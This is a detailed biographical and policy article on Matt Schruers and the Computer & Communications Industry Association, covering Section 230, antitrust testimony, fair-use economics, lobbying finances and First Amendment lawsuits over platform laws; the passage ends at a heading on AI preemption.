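# Matt Schruers: from technology lawyer to president of CCIA

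## Legal education, early practice and the trade group he joined, to 2005

Matt Schruers is an American technology lawyer and the president and chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that companies pay to represent their industry's shared interests to governments, courts and the public. He speaks for CCIA before Congress, the courts and the executive branch, according to his official CCIA biography, *Matthew Schruers*. His career matters to the debate on AI law because CCIA opposes separate AI rules in each American state, and he came to that argument after some twenty years of work on the older question of how far the law should hold a technology company responsible for what other people do with its service.

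### Training and law practice

Schruers took his BA at Duke University and his law degree at the University of Virginia, where he sat on the *Virginia Law Review*'s editorial board. In March 2002 he published a "note", the term American law reviews use for an article written by a student.

Until 2005 he practised at the law firm Morrison & Foerster. USCC's *Matthew Schruers*, a biography on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists his fields there as intellectual property, antitrust and administrative law. CCIA (2019), the announcement of his promotion to president, adds intermediary liability as a separate speciality and lists "regulatory and appellate litigation" instead of administrative law. The two lists are compatible, since much administrative law consists of challenging regulators in the appeal courts. Neither source names a client or a case.

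### How intermediary liability works

Intermediary liability is an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post or do. Suppose a user of a discussion site falsely claims that a local doctor forged his medical degree. The doctor can sue the user for libel, but whether he can also sue the site depends on which rule applies.

Under the older common law, liability for libel depended on the defendant's role, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). A newspaper or book publisher is liable for a libel on the same terms as the author, while a distributor, such as a bookseller or news vendor, is liable only if he knew of the libel or had reason to know. If a court treated the discussion site as a distributor, the doctor would have a claim against it if it left the post up after he wrote to complain.

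Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars that claim. A court may not treat an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of material that somebody else provided. Courts have read those words to cover distributors as well as publishers. The doctor therefore loses against the site even if he warned it and it did nothing, and he can recover only from the person who wrote the post.

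If the user instead posts a scanned copy of a book the doctor wrote, Section 230 does not protect the site, because copyright is covered by the notice-and-takedown system of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under that system, the site is protected only if it did not know of the infringement, did not profit directly from it, and removes the copy quickly once the doctor sends a proper notice. The user can send a counter-notice and have the material restored. A site that ignores the doctor's letters about both the libel and the book is still protected from the libel claim, but must defend the copyright claim on the merits.

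Congress wrote Section 230 in reaction to two New York cases. In 1991 a federal court rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because it exercised little or no editorial control over its forums and had no reason to know of the statements. In 1995 a state trial court held a rival, Prodigy, liable as a publisher because it screened and edited what its users posted. Together, the rulings left a service worse off if it tried to keep its boards clean, which Representative Christopher Cox, a sponsor of Section 230, told the House was "backward".

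The prevailing reading of the statute came from a federal appeals court in 1997. Somebody had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and given the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats, complained, and sued when the company was slow to act and similar posts kept appearing. He argued that America Online had become liable as a distributor once he gave it notice. The court rejected this argument, for reasons that the Supreme Court of California later adopted. It reasoned that if a service could be sued for leaving a post up but not for deleting it, the service would delete posts on demand without checking who was right. It would also stop looking for bad material, since anything it found would count as notice. And anyone who disliked a post would have a free way to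 threaten the service that carried it.

Section 230 also bars liability under any state or local law that is inconsistent with it. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it bears on the later dispute about AI. The California judges saw a practical value in a single national rule. They reasoned that if California alone allowed suits against distributors, people from all over the country would try to bring their defamation claims there. The defendant had raised this point, as had eBay in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

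### What Schruers published in 2002

Schruers wrote about the liability of online services while the case law was still young. His first published work on the subject was a sixty-page student note in the *Virginia Law Review*, "The History and Economics of ISP Liability for Third Party Content". (An ISP is an internet service provider, and "third party content" is what its users post.) The title does not indicate which liability rule he preferred.

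The most informative later citation of the note is in a footnote to Lichtman and Posner's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004). There they distinguish an immunity, which protects a company whatever it does, from a safe harbour, which protects it only if it takes certain precautions. Section 230 is usually read as an immunity and the copyright statute as a safe harbour. They add that "some commentators" would read Section 230 as a safe harbour too, covering only services that had themselves tried to block indecent or otherwise inappropriate material, and they cite footnote 61 of Schruers's note for this reading.

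The citation shows that Schruers knew of the safe-harbour reading in 2002, but it is not evidence that the future head of CCIA once favoured a narrower Section 230. It refers to a single footnote, in which he may have proposed the reading, reported it from others, or mentioned it in order to reject it.

In the same year, he and the lawyer Jonathan Band also published *Safe Harbors Against the Liability Hurricane* (Band and Schruers, 2002) in the *Cardozo Arts & Entertainment Law Journal*. The article covers both the Communications Decency Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Its title applies "safe harbors" to both statutes, a looser usage than Lichtman and Posner's, but this doesn't indicate how Band and Schruers read Section 230. The two publications show that Schruers was already working on both of the main American models of intermediary liability three years before he joined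 CCIA.

### The argument over immunity

Easterbrook (2003), writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago in *Doe v. GTE Corporation*, showed some sympathy for the safe-harbour reading. People had secretly filmed university athletes in locker rooms and showers and sold the tapes online, and the athletes sued the company that hosted the sellers' websites. Judge Easterbrook pointed out that if Section 230 protects a host whether or not it takes precautions, a sensible host will take none, because precautions cost money and drive away customers. That is a strange result for a provision that Congress headed "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material".

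Easterbrook offered two other ways to read the text. The sentence about publishers and speakers might only define who qualifies for Section 230's separate protection for services that remove offensive material. Or it might bar only claims, such as libel, that depend on treating the service as a publisher, and leave states free to regulate hosts as intermediaries. Under either reading, a state could require a host to protect third parties. The athletes lost because they had found no state law that imposed such a duty, so Easterbrook did not have to choose between the readings. He did not cite Schruers. He acknowledged that four federal appeals courts had accepted the broad immunity and none had rejected it.

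Lichtman and Posner, both law professors at the University of Chicago, made the economic case for liability. They were writing about viruses and other malicious code, but their argument applies more broadly. Virus writers are hard to trace, and when the police find them, they can seldom pay for the damage. The internet provider controls the gateway through which the code reaches the network, so it is well placed to stop some of it. When a wrongdoer is out of reach and someone else could limit the harm, the law commonly holds that second party liable too. For example, employers are liable for their employees' torts, and bars are sometimes liable for accidents caused by customers they served.

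The standard objection to liability is that providers would overreact. Suppose a provider makes $5 a month from a subscriber who won't pay more than he does now, while his friends and the shops he buys from gain $30 from having him online. If the expected cost of being sued over his activity is $8, the provider will drop him, even though everyone together would be better off if he stayed. Lichtman and Posner accept that this problem is real but reject immunity as the solution. They observe that restaurants also bring trade to their neighbours, yet nobody proposes to exempt restaurants from the health code for that reason. They would keep the liability and pay a subsidy to hold such subscribers online. With a $4 subsidy in this example, the provider keeps the customer and still has a reason to watch for viruses.

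They respond similarly to the worry that holding providers liable would make users careless about protecting themselves. Drivers are liable for running over pedestrians, they note, even though pedestrians can take care too. The law can adjust each side's share of the blame so that both have a reason to be careful.

This is persuasive for viruses, which nobody wants, but less so for speech. A provider can identify malicious code without asking whether it is true, whereas the host of the post about the doctor would have to investigate his degree. It is also hard to see how a government could subsidise keeping individual disputed posts online, so the objection about overreaction still largely applies to libel. Easterbrook's objection also still applies, because blanket immunity rewards a host that looks away. The Supreme Court of California conceded in 2006 that broad immunity had "some troubling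 consequences", and left it to Congress to change the law.

Lichtman and Posner also objected that courts had read the federal statutes to preempt state laws that would otherwise have encouraged providers to take due care. Such preemption lets a company that operates in every state follow one rule instead of fifty.

### CCIA before Schruers

CCIA was founded in 1972, more than thirty years before Schruers joined. Over the following decades it was active in the antitrust cases against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft, each then dominant in its market. It wanted the government to intervene against powerful companies in those cases, though it has more recently opposed technology bills. It also wanted the government and the courts to hold back from imposing liability for users' speech, and it supported Section 230 when Congress passed it.

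The association's motto, "open markets, open systems, and open networks", is broad enough to cover both positions. A small software company could want both a strict law against a monopolist's control of the operating system and protection from a flood of libel suits.

Ed Black had led CCIA since 1995. Before that, he had spent nearly a decade as its vice president and general counsel, according to *Edward Black*, a biography on the payments-industry news site PYMNTS. His earlier career was mostly in government. He worked for two members of Congress, Louis Stokes and John LaFalce, and handled relations with Congress for several secretaries of state and commerce, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. He later represented high-tech companies in private practice.

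Black was the association's public face during the Microsoft litigation. When he retired, CCIA recalled his appearances on CNN and PBS and said American and European regulators had trusted him during the case. This was an employer's tribute, and the regulators may not have agreed. CCIA and Microsoft settled in 2004, the year before Schruers joined.

Under Black, the association's agenda covered international trade, federal procurement, privacy, open standards, telecommunications, competition and intellectual property. Schruers had practised competition and intellectual property law at Morrison & Foerster, which he left for CCIA in 2005.

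## Law and policy work at CCIA, 2005 to 2019

Schruers joined CCIA in 2005 and became Vice President for Law and Policy in 2010. CCIA (2019) announced his promotion to Chief Operating Officer on 14 June 2019. The announcement does not include his title for his first five years. In December 2019 the board voted to make him president, and he took over at the start of 2020, after Ed Black retired on 31 December. Black stayed on the board as "CEO Emeritus" and remained a senior adviser, according to CCIA.

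### The House hearing on news and the platforms

On 11 June 2019, three days before CCIA announced that he would be Chief Operating Officer, Schruers testified to the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee at the first hearing in an investigation of online competition. The subcommittee's chairman, David Cicilline, called the investigation the first significant one into antitrust by Congress in decades. According to the committee's transcript of the hearing, *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 1* (2020), he began with the press, saying that newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen from $49 billion in 2006 to $15.6 billion in 2017. He blamed weak antitrust enforcement rather than the arrival of the internet.

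Critics of Google and Facebook said publishers depended on the two companies for readers while competing with them for advertising. The companies had taken in more than $60 billion from online advertising the previous year, most of the total. Cicilline said a single change by Facebook had cut its traffic to one magazine by 90 percent. "We get the liability, and they get the money," said David Chavern, president of the News Media Alliance, which represents about 2,000 publishers. He complained that Section 230 shielded the platforms even when they made money from his members' articles.

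Cicilline and the committee's senior Republican, Doug Collins, had introduced the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act in response. Axios' *Antitrust exemption may not save news publishers* (2019) reported that members of both parties backed it. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on terms of sale, so publishers could not bargain with Google as a group. The bill would have let them do so for four years. A newspaper that withdraws from Google on its own loses readers, while Google can show another paper's story instead, but Google also has something to lose if hundreds withdraw together.

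Schruers replied that newspapers began to decline in the 1980s, before the companies in question existed. That is a fair point about the start of the decline, but Cicilline's figures began in 2006, when Google was already a large seller of advertising. Schruers also argued that digital services sent publishers 10 billion viewers a month. In its summary of his testimony, CCIA (2019) added that traffic to news websites had risen 40 percent between 2014 and 2017. The publishers did not dispute that they had more readers. Kevin Riley, editor of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, said his paper's audience had never been larger, but complained that its finances had worsened.

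Schruers made a stronger case against the bill. He said competitors who collude tend to raise prices and let quality fall. Congress had already tried an exemption for newspapers in 1970, when broadcasting threatened them, and he said that law was widely regarded as a failure and, by some accounts, had fostered press monopolies. He suggested tax incentives, grants and new forms of non-profit status instead. Gene Kimmelman of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who wanted much stronger enforcement against the platforms, also warned Congress against creating new monopoly power to fight existing monopoly power.

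Cicilline then pressed Schruers on whether Google had a monopoly. To decide that, an antitrust enforcer first defines a market by asking where customers would go if the price rose or the quality fell. If enough would switch to another product, that product belongs in the same market. Cicilline said that Google handled 94 percent of searches on smartphones. Schruers answered that phone users could also ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant, or a smart speaker. He said a 94 percent share of a properly defined market would deserve attention, but smartphone search might not be one. Cicilline replied that he knew of no economist who thought smartphone search was competitive.

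Schruers described the standard method but gave no figures for how many people would switch. His answer also did not address the complaint about advertising, since Google and Facebook took most online advertising revenue however one defines search. He said that publishers and platforms "fight fiercely for ad dollars" and offered this as evidence of healthy competition. Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objected that the platforms controlled publishers' access to readers.

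The witnesses disagreed about how much advertising money publishers received. Representative Val Demings cited an estimate that publishers got 30 cents of each dollar spent on digital advertising. Schruers said she had the numbers reversed and that publishers usually kept 70 percent, citing a British government report. David Pitofsky, general counsel of News Corp, thought the committee would find that Demings was closer. Both figures could be right if they are shares of different amounts. For example, if agencies and buying tools take 57 cents of an advertiser's dollar before it reaches the platform, and the platform passes on 70 percent of the remaining 43 cents, the publisher gets about 30 cents.

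Schruers's written testimony cited a University of Melbourne study for the idea that publishers can "road test" stories on social media. Representative Joe Neguse asked who had commissioned the study. Schruers did not know, and Neguse told him it was Facebook. Eggerton's *Ed Black Retiring at CCIA* listed Facebook among the association's members that December. Schruers had therefore cited research paid for by a company whose interests he represented, apparently without realising it, though the funding does not make the study wrong.

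Hubbard also compared the platforms' conduct with what the government had sued Microsoft for nearly twenty years earlier. She said many people believed that the Microsoft case, which CCIA had supported, had made room for Google. Schruers told Neguse that CCIA had never supported any antitrust exemption, and that its members were subject to the antitrust laws like other companies. His answer was consistent with CCIA's history, though he did not suggest that the government should sue any of its members.

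### Chinese censorship as a trade barrier

Four years earlier, Schruers had asked the government to do more for internet companies abroad. On 15 June 2015, he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year. He argued that Chinese internet censorship, usually discussed as a violation of human rights, was also an unlawful barrier to trade.

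Schruers based his legal case on China's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO). China had promised to open certain online services to foreign companies. It also had to treat those companies no worse than its own, publish its rules, and allow some review of official decisions. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that blocking a foreign website without announcement or explanation breaks those commitments (hearing record, *Commercial Cyber Espionage and Barriers to Digital Trade in China*, 2015).

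WTO rules allow a government to restrict trade to protect public morals or public order, but only if the restriction is necessary, no milder measure is available, and the government applies it without favouritism. Schruers gave examples in which China had blocked American services on grounds of public morals while allowing similar Chinese services with fewer restrictions, according to CCIA (2015). On this argument, it doesn't matter whether the censors want to control society or protect local firms, because the rules concern how a government treats foreign services.

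Schruers overstated his case when he said that the legality of internet censorship was "not really a legal question any longer". The two WTO rulings he relied on concerned online gambling and audiovisual products. They supported his reading of the rules, but no WTO panel had ruled on China's filtering system, which he was urging the United States to pursue as a trade dispute.

His economic evidence was mixed too. He cited growth in American exports of digitally enabled services from $282.1 billion in 2007 to $356.1 billion in 2011, but those totals cover the whole world and do not show what Chinese blocking cost. More specifically, he argued that Chinese internet companies were raising money on American stock markets, and that investors valued them highly because their American rivals could not compete freely in China.

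While he was vice president, Schruers also testified to the U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade. According to CCIA, he called "differing laws" one of the oldest barriers to digital trade. The association's written filing listed "unbalanced intermediary liability regimes" as another barrier. This extended his early subject, websites' liability for what their users post, to trade policy, since a website that Section 230 protects in the United States may be liable for the same post abroad.

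Representative Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota made a similar complaint at the 2019 House hearing about new European copyright rules, which each country would write into its own law. He said companies would have to work within a "patchwork of different laws", follow the strictest everywhere, or leave some countries. He added that people from small states worry about California and New York dictating a market. CCIA later argued against separate state laws on AI on similar grounds.

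### Fair use and one-sixth of the economy

CCIA also wanted other countries to adopt American law on fair use, which allows people to use a copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the market for it. In 2003, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a search engine could copy a photographer's pictures and display small versions in its results, partly because this helped the public find information.

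To show how much depended on such rules, CCIA commissioned a series of studies from Capital Trade, a Washington consultancy. *Fair Use in the U.S. Economy* (Rogers, Szamosszegi and Jaszi, 2007) estimated that companies benefiting from fair use accounted for one-sixth of American GDP in 2006. A later edition (Szamosszegi and McCleary, 2017) put their share at 16 percent in 2014, or $2.8 trillion, and their workforce at 18 million. The most recent edition (Szamosszegi, 2025) put their share at 18 percent in 2023, or $4.9 trillion.

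To calculate their figure, Szamosszegi and McCleary first listed a set of legal rules, which they called "fair use" for short, although fair use is only one of them. The list includes the rule that nobody can own a fact, the expiry of copyright, the right to resell a purchased book, and the safe harbour for websites that host users' material. They then chose the industries that rely on these rules. "Core" industries, which include software, education and every internet-based industry, "either would not exist, or would be much smaller" without these rules. "Non-core" industries do much of their business with core industries.

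Finally, they totaled the value added of all these industries. Value added is what a business produces minus what it buys from other businesses, so the same dollar is not counted twice. The core industries accounted for about 10 percent of GDP, and the non-core industries made up the rest of the total.

This total measures the size of the industries, not how much the copyright rules add to them. Measuring that would require an estimate of how much the industries would produce without the rules. Suppose an architecture firm adds $1 million a year to GDP and copies a few protected documents under fair use. Without fair use, it might pay $10,000 a year for licences and carry on as before. Fair use is then worth $10,000 a year to the firm, and less to the economy as a whole, because the licence fee would go to someone else. The method counts the full $1 million. It treats a search engine the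 same way, although a search engine could not realistically get permission for trillions of copies and might lose most of its business without fair use.

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, made this objection in detail. Ford (2018) wrote in *Fair Use and the Economy* that, by the same logic, electricity would be responsible for the whole economy because every industry uses it, yet electric utilities account for only about 5 percent of GDP. He also compared Britain, which has a fairly broad copyright exception called "fair dealing", with seven European countries that have narrower ones. In five of the seven, manufacturers of computers, electronics and optical products employed a larger share of the labour force than in Britain. The share was 0.42 percent in Britain, 0.72 percent in Germany and 0.82 percent in Sweden.

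The comparison suggests that this industry can thrive without a broad exception. It does not show that the industry could do without any exceptions, since all seven countries have some. Ford accepted that industries vary between countries for many other reasons. He also found no gain in Singapore's growth after it adopted American-style fair use in 2005. That test is weak, because he could compare Singapore only with Botswana, Hong Kong and Thailand, and a global recession fell in the middle of the period. His basic objection does not depend on either test.

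The copyright industries had used much the same method first. In 2007 they were claiming to account for about 11 percent of GDP, and CCIA set out to claim a larger share, according to Next TV's *Fair Use Worth $4.5 Trillion, Say Computer Companies*. CCIA's total included the copyright industries themselves, so both sides were taking credit for some of the same output. *Copyright Defenders Don't Realize That New 'Fair Use' Report Mocks Their Own*, from the technology blog Techdirt, calls both numbers "clearly bogus" and says CCIA's was meant to make the other side's look silly.

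By 2017 CCIA was using the studies in earnest, even if they had begun as mockery. Schruers moderated the online launch of the new edition that June and described it as "objective data quantifying the economic benefit of balanced copyright", though the study did not measure that benefit. He wanted American negotiators to use it in trade talks, according to CCIA's *Study Shows Fair Use Industries Make Up One Sixth Of The Economy* (2017). At the same launch, Szamosszegi explained how one might design a study of the trade gains if Mexico and Canada adopted fair use, which was much closer to what the negotiators needed to know.

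In the 2017 edition, Szamosszegi and McCleary also made an early version of the industry's copyright argument about AI. They wrote that machine learning depends on copying material that may be under copyright, and that courts had found this type of copying lawful. The precedent they described was the 2003 search-engine case, which did not concern machine learning. By 2025 AI was central to how the association presented the research, and its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, credited flexible copyright law with supporting "U.S. leadership in AI" (CCIA, 2025).

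### Teaching

By June 2019, Schruers had also taught intellectual property and internet law part-time for more than ten years as an adjunct professor. He taught at the Georgetown University Law Center, in Georgetown's graduate programme in Communication, Culture and Technology, and at American University's Washington College of Law. A later biography, the Family Online Safety Institute's *Matt Schruers*, refers to his teaching in the past tense.

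## President of CCIA since 2020: members, priorities and lawsuits

Schruers became president of CCIA in January 2020. The association's annual revenue grew from $6.7 million that year to $24 million by 2024, when it was also suing states over their internet laws. He later became chief executive as well, by 4 March 2026 at the latest. CCIA's tax filings give his title as "President" in every year through 2024, while a statement of that date calls him "President and CEO" (CCIA, 2026).

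### Who pays, and for whom he speaks

CCIA's member companies elect its board for three-year terms, and the board sets the president's pay on a committee's advice, according to *Computer and Communications Industry*, Siviq's digest of the association's 2024 tax filing. Schruers therefore answers to the companies he represents. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists directors from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar. Ed Black is chairman, and Amazon's Daniel O'Connor is vice chairman.

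Meta is a member too, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical account of technology lobbying in Europe. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, lists CCIA among its trade associations. In 2022 Apple World Today also named eBay, Intel, Intuit and Samsung as members.

These companies have different stakes in AI. Google, Meta and Amazon train large models, and Google and Amazon also rent computing power to other developers. Intel and Samsung make chips. Apple, eBay and Intuit mainly add AI to products that people buy for other reasons, though Apple also trains some models. A law on frontier models, the most capable of their time, would apply to only a handful of members, but a law on chatbots or automated decisions could apply to nearly all of them.

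These sources do not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as CCIA members, but none of them gives a complete list. *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (Chon, 2024) reported that OpenAI joined BSA, another trade group, in July 2024 and that Microsoft already belonged to it. Both companies could also be CCIA members, since Cloudflare belongs to both groups. In March 2026, CCIA and three other trade groups signed a letter defending Anthropic in its dispute with the federal government, but this does not show that Anthropic is a member, because trade groups can also defend nonmembers.

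### Revenue, pay and lobbying

The figures below for 2019 to 2023 come from ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association*, and those for 2024 come from Siviq. Pay includes benefits. Schruers was not yet president in 2019.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Schruers's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.6 million | $6.8 million | $248,000 |
| 2020 | $6.7 million | $5.9 million | $325,000 |
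| 2021 | $13.2 million | $12.6 million | $360,000 |
| 2022 | $84.1 million | $83.2 million | $497,000 |
| 2023 | $18.9 million | $18.1 million | $497,000 |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $24.4 million | $547,000 |

Schruers's pay more than doubled in five years but was still less than the about $583,000 Black earned in 2015, when CCIA's revenue was a quarter of its 2024 level.

In 2022, CCIA received an unusually large $80 million in contributions and spent nearly all of it that year, including less than $4 million on salaries and executive pay. Congress was then considering the antitrust bill that CCIA fought hardest, so the campaign against it probably explains much of the increase. American law lets trade associations keep their contributors' names private, so the public cannot see which members paid.

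In 2024 CCIA spent $7.3 million on advertising, $6.7 million on staff, $2.5 million on lawyers and $1.5 million on policy studies. It paid outside lobbyists $905,000, under 4 percent of its spending. That figure understates CCIA's efforts to influence legislation, because its own staff also lobby and much of its advertising and research serves the same purpose.

Its largest members spend far more on lobbying in their own names. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $5.3 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026 and Meta nearly $6 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Two other technology trade groups, TechNet and NetChoice, spent $440,000 and $60,000 in the same three months. Through CCIA, a company that has argued against a bill on its own behalf can also have Schruers make the argument on behalf of an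 industry.

CCIA also has a political action committee, which collects personal donations and gives them to candidates. Schruers signed its report for the second half of 2025 (CCIA PAC, 2026).

### How the association works

CCIA has its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. In 2024 the European operation had ten employees and cost $4 million. CCIA also runs four centres, for litigation, research, state policy, and space and radio spectrum.

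Much of CCIA's work is opposing individual bills. Within twelve days in February 2026, CCIA's *News* announced testimony or hearings in Hawaii, Nebraska, Oregon, Maine and Maryland. The research centre supplies numbers for its arguments, and if a bill passes, the litigation centre may challenge it in court. CCIA also files amicus briefs. In September 2025, it joined other trade groups in asking Washington State's highest court to overturn a $35 million fine on Meta for breaking the state's political advertising rules.

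The association's priorities outside AI are competition, copyright, online safety, privacy and trade. Schruers had worked on copyright the longest. CCIA defends fair use and opposes what it calls "link taxes", laws that would make platforms pay publishers for news that appears on their services. It objected to an Oregon bill of this kind in February 2026. Google and Meta would pay most of the cost of such laws, as they would have under the bargaining bill that Schruers testified against in 2019.

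CCIA's main federal target on online safety has been the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. For a social network, that could mean redesigning its feeds and defending against lawsuits over them. The association drafted changes to the bill and gave them to congressional leaders. In its tax filing, it took credit for aiding "the successful prevention of passage into law". The Senate had passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. CCIA had powerful allies, including some of its own members, so its share of the credit is hard to judge.

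Privacy rules limit how companies collect and use personal data, which Google and Meta need to target their advertisements. CCIA's arguments about these rules tend to focus on cost. It publicised a survey that estimated that technology businesses in Britain spend £5.3 billion a year complying with the country's data protection rules. Such an estimate can help a government look for waste, but it does not measure what the rules are worth to the people whose data they protect.

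In trade policy, CCIA's chief concern is foreign taxes and fees on American internet companies. It has urged European leaders to reject a 3 percent tax on digital services. Such taxes usually apply to revenue rather than profit, so a company that makes $20 in profit on every $100 in sales would pay $3, or 15 percent of its profit, and one that makes only $5 would pay 60 percent. CCIA has also fought proposals that could make large websites pay European telephone companies for the traffic they send. It argues that both charges are barriers to trade, as Schruers argued about Chinese censorship in 2015.

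### The campaign to save Prime

The biggest competition policy fight of Schruers's presidency was over the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bipartisan bill led in the Senate by Amy Klobuchar. It would have barred the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platform. Amazon, for example, could not have used its search results to push a rival's better-selling batteries below its own brand.

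CCIA reserved $8.4 million of television advertising and $200,000 of digital advertising for March and April 2022, Apple World Today reported, citing the tracking firm AdImpact. Those two months of advertisements cost more than the association's revenue in 2020. One advertisement warned that the bill could "break Prime's guaranteed two-day free delivery" and told viewers to contact their senators.

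The slogan had some basis. Many independent sellers qualify for Amazon's Prime label by paying Amazon to store and ship their goods. The bill would have limited a platform's power to give sellers better placement in return for buying another of its services, so Amazon might have had to give equal treatment to sellers who used other, possibly slower, delivery companies. But the bill did not ban fast delivery, and Amazon could still have required every seller to meet the same deadline. Technology companies also said the bill would weaken security and make it harder to remove harmful products, which Klobuchar and other supporters denied.

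A Senate committee had approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. It is impossible to say whether the advertisements caused the bill to fail.

Critics see CCIA as a mouthpiece for its largest members. SOMO lists CCIA's warnings about the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on dominant platforms, among the work that supported "Big Tech's lobbying arguments". The criticism is sharper because CCIA had once urged the government to act against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft, but was now buying advertisements to protect Amazon and had Amazon, Apple and Google on its board.

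CCIA answers that its principles have not changed. Its *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), filed with two other groups in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Amazon, repeated its old motto about open markets. When the commission brought the case in September 2023, Schruers said that smart antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers and that the suit would leave shoppers with fewer products and higher prices.

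CCIA's opposition to the 2022 bill was arguably consistent with its position in the Microsoft case. In that case, a court heard evidence about one company's conduct and its effects, while the bill would have imposed special rules on several companies in advance. That argument is weaker for the Amazon case, which, like the Microsoft case, was an ordinary lawsuit about one company's conduct. CCIA may have been right that the government's theory was weak, but it sided with a company that helps to govern it, which makes its opinion less useful as independent evidence.

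### Who decides what a platform carries

Under Schruers, CCIA has become best known for lawsuits over the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. It brought several of them with NetChoice. The first two arose from complaints that social media companies were silencing conservatives.

Florida's Senate Bill 7072, which became law in May 2021, applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users, as JURIST's *US appeals court temporarily bars Florida social media law* (2022) explained. It forbade them to ban political candidates, hide their posts or change where posts about them appeared in a feed, and gave similar protection to "journalistic enterprises". Texas's House Bill 20 went further, prohibiting large platforms from removing or demoting anyone's posts because of their viewpoint.

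CCIA and NetChoice argued that platforms exercise editorial judgement when they choose which posts to show, as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print, and that a state may not dictate those choices. The states replied that platforms carry other people's speech and are closer to telephone companies, which must serve everyone. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, largely accepted the associations' argument and kept most of Florida's law on hold. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that had supported the challenge, contrasted this ruling with one eleven days earlier, when the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans let the Texas law take effect. The Supreme Court soon blocked the Texas law again while it considered the dispute.

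On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings and sent the cases back. The associations had challenged the laws in their entirety, which requires a court to compare all of a statute's lawful applications with its unlawful ones. The lower courts had looked mostly at feeds such as Facebook's and had not considered how the laws might affect email filters, customer reviews or payment apps, where the argument about editorial judgement could be weaker. But the majority indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about its main feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

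CCIA thus won on the central principle but did not win the cases, which continued in the lower courts. Neither law was in force after the ruling. In September 2025 the two associations asked the Florida trial court to decide their case without a trial.

Platforms rely on Section 230 when someone sues them over a user's post, but they claim a publisher's freedom to choose when Florida tells them what to carry. These positions are awkward together but legally compatible, since Congress can spare a company from liability for an editorial decision without denying that the company made one. The combination gives platforms an editor's freedom with much less of an editor's liability, which helps explain why politicians of both parties object to it.

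### Age limits and app stores

The later suits are about children. Florida's House Bill 3, from 2024, bars platforms with "addictive features" from letting anyone under 14 hold an account and requires a parent's consent for those aged 14 or 15. CCIA and NetChoice sued that October. They argued that the state was cutting young people off from places where they read, post and discuss lawful content, and that parents could already restrict their children's use of the platforms.

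Judge Mark Walker blocked the account limits in June 2025 as likely unconstitutional, though he left in place a requirement to delete a child's account when a parent asks. In November the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to suspend his order. Judge Elizabeth Branch's majority opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*, accepted that the law affects speech but found that it would probably be upheld, because it serves a substantial government interest that the state would achieve less effectively without it.

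That test is more forgiving than the one courts use when a law singles out speech for its message, so much depends on whether one sees House Bill 3 as regulating product design or speech. The text partly supports Florida because it applies to platforms with particular features. But the remedy is to close the whole account, including the parts a teenager uses to follow the news or talk to friends. Calvert (2026) noted in *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* that the ruling lifted the block only while the appeal continued, so it was not a final judgment. CCIA has acknowledged that Florida can enforce the law before the courts fully hear the First Amendment questions.

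Texas's Senate Bill 2420 puts the age check earlier, at the app store. The store must verify every user's age and get a parent's consent each time someone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in one. CCIA sued on 16 October 2025, arguing that adults would have to prove their age before downloading even a newspaper or Bible app, and that teenagers would need permission for material the state has no power to forbid them. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on 23 December, just before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy a book. Texas appealed.

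Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld a different Texas law, which required age checks on pornography sites. States may keep pornography from minors, but app stores offer almost every kind of content, so CCIA's argument is stronger here than it would be against a narrower law.

The app-store laws also divide the association's members. They place the main burden on Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores, while Meta has publicly supported having app stores check ages and obtain parents' consent. By suing, CCIA sided with Apple and Google, both of which have directors on its board. In February 2026, it brought a similar First Amendment challenge to Utah's law, which also requires app stores to verify ages and get parental consent for minors.

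## CCIA's AI policy under Schruers, 2023 to December 2026

CCIA wants Congress to set one national rule for AI in place of separate state rules. Schruers has argued for this himself a few times, but the association's economist and state policy staff have done most of the advocacy.

### What preemption would do

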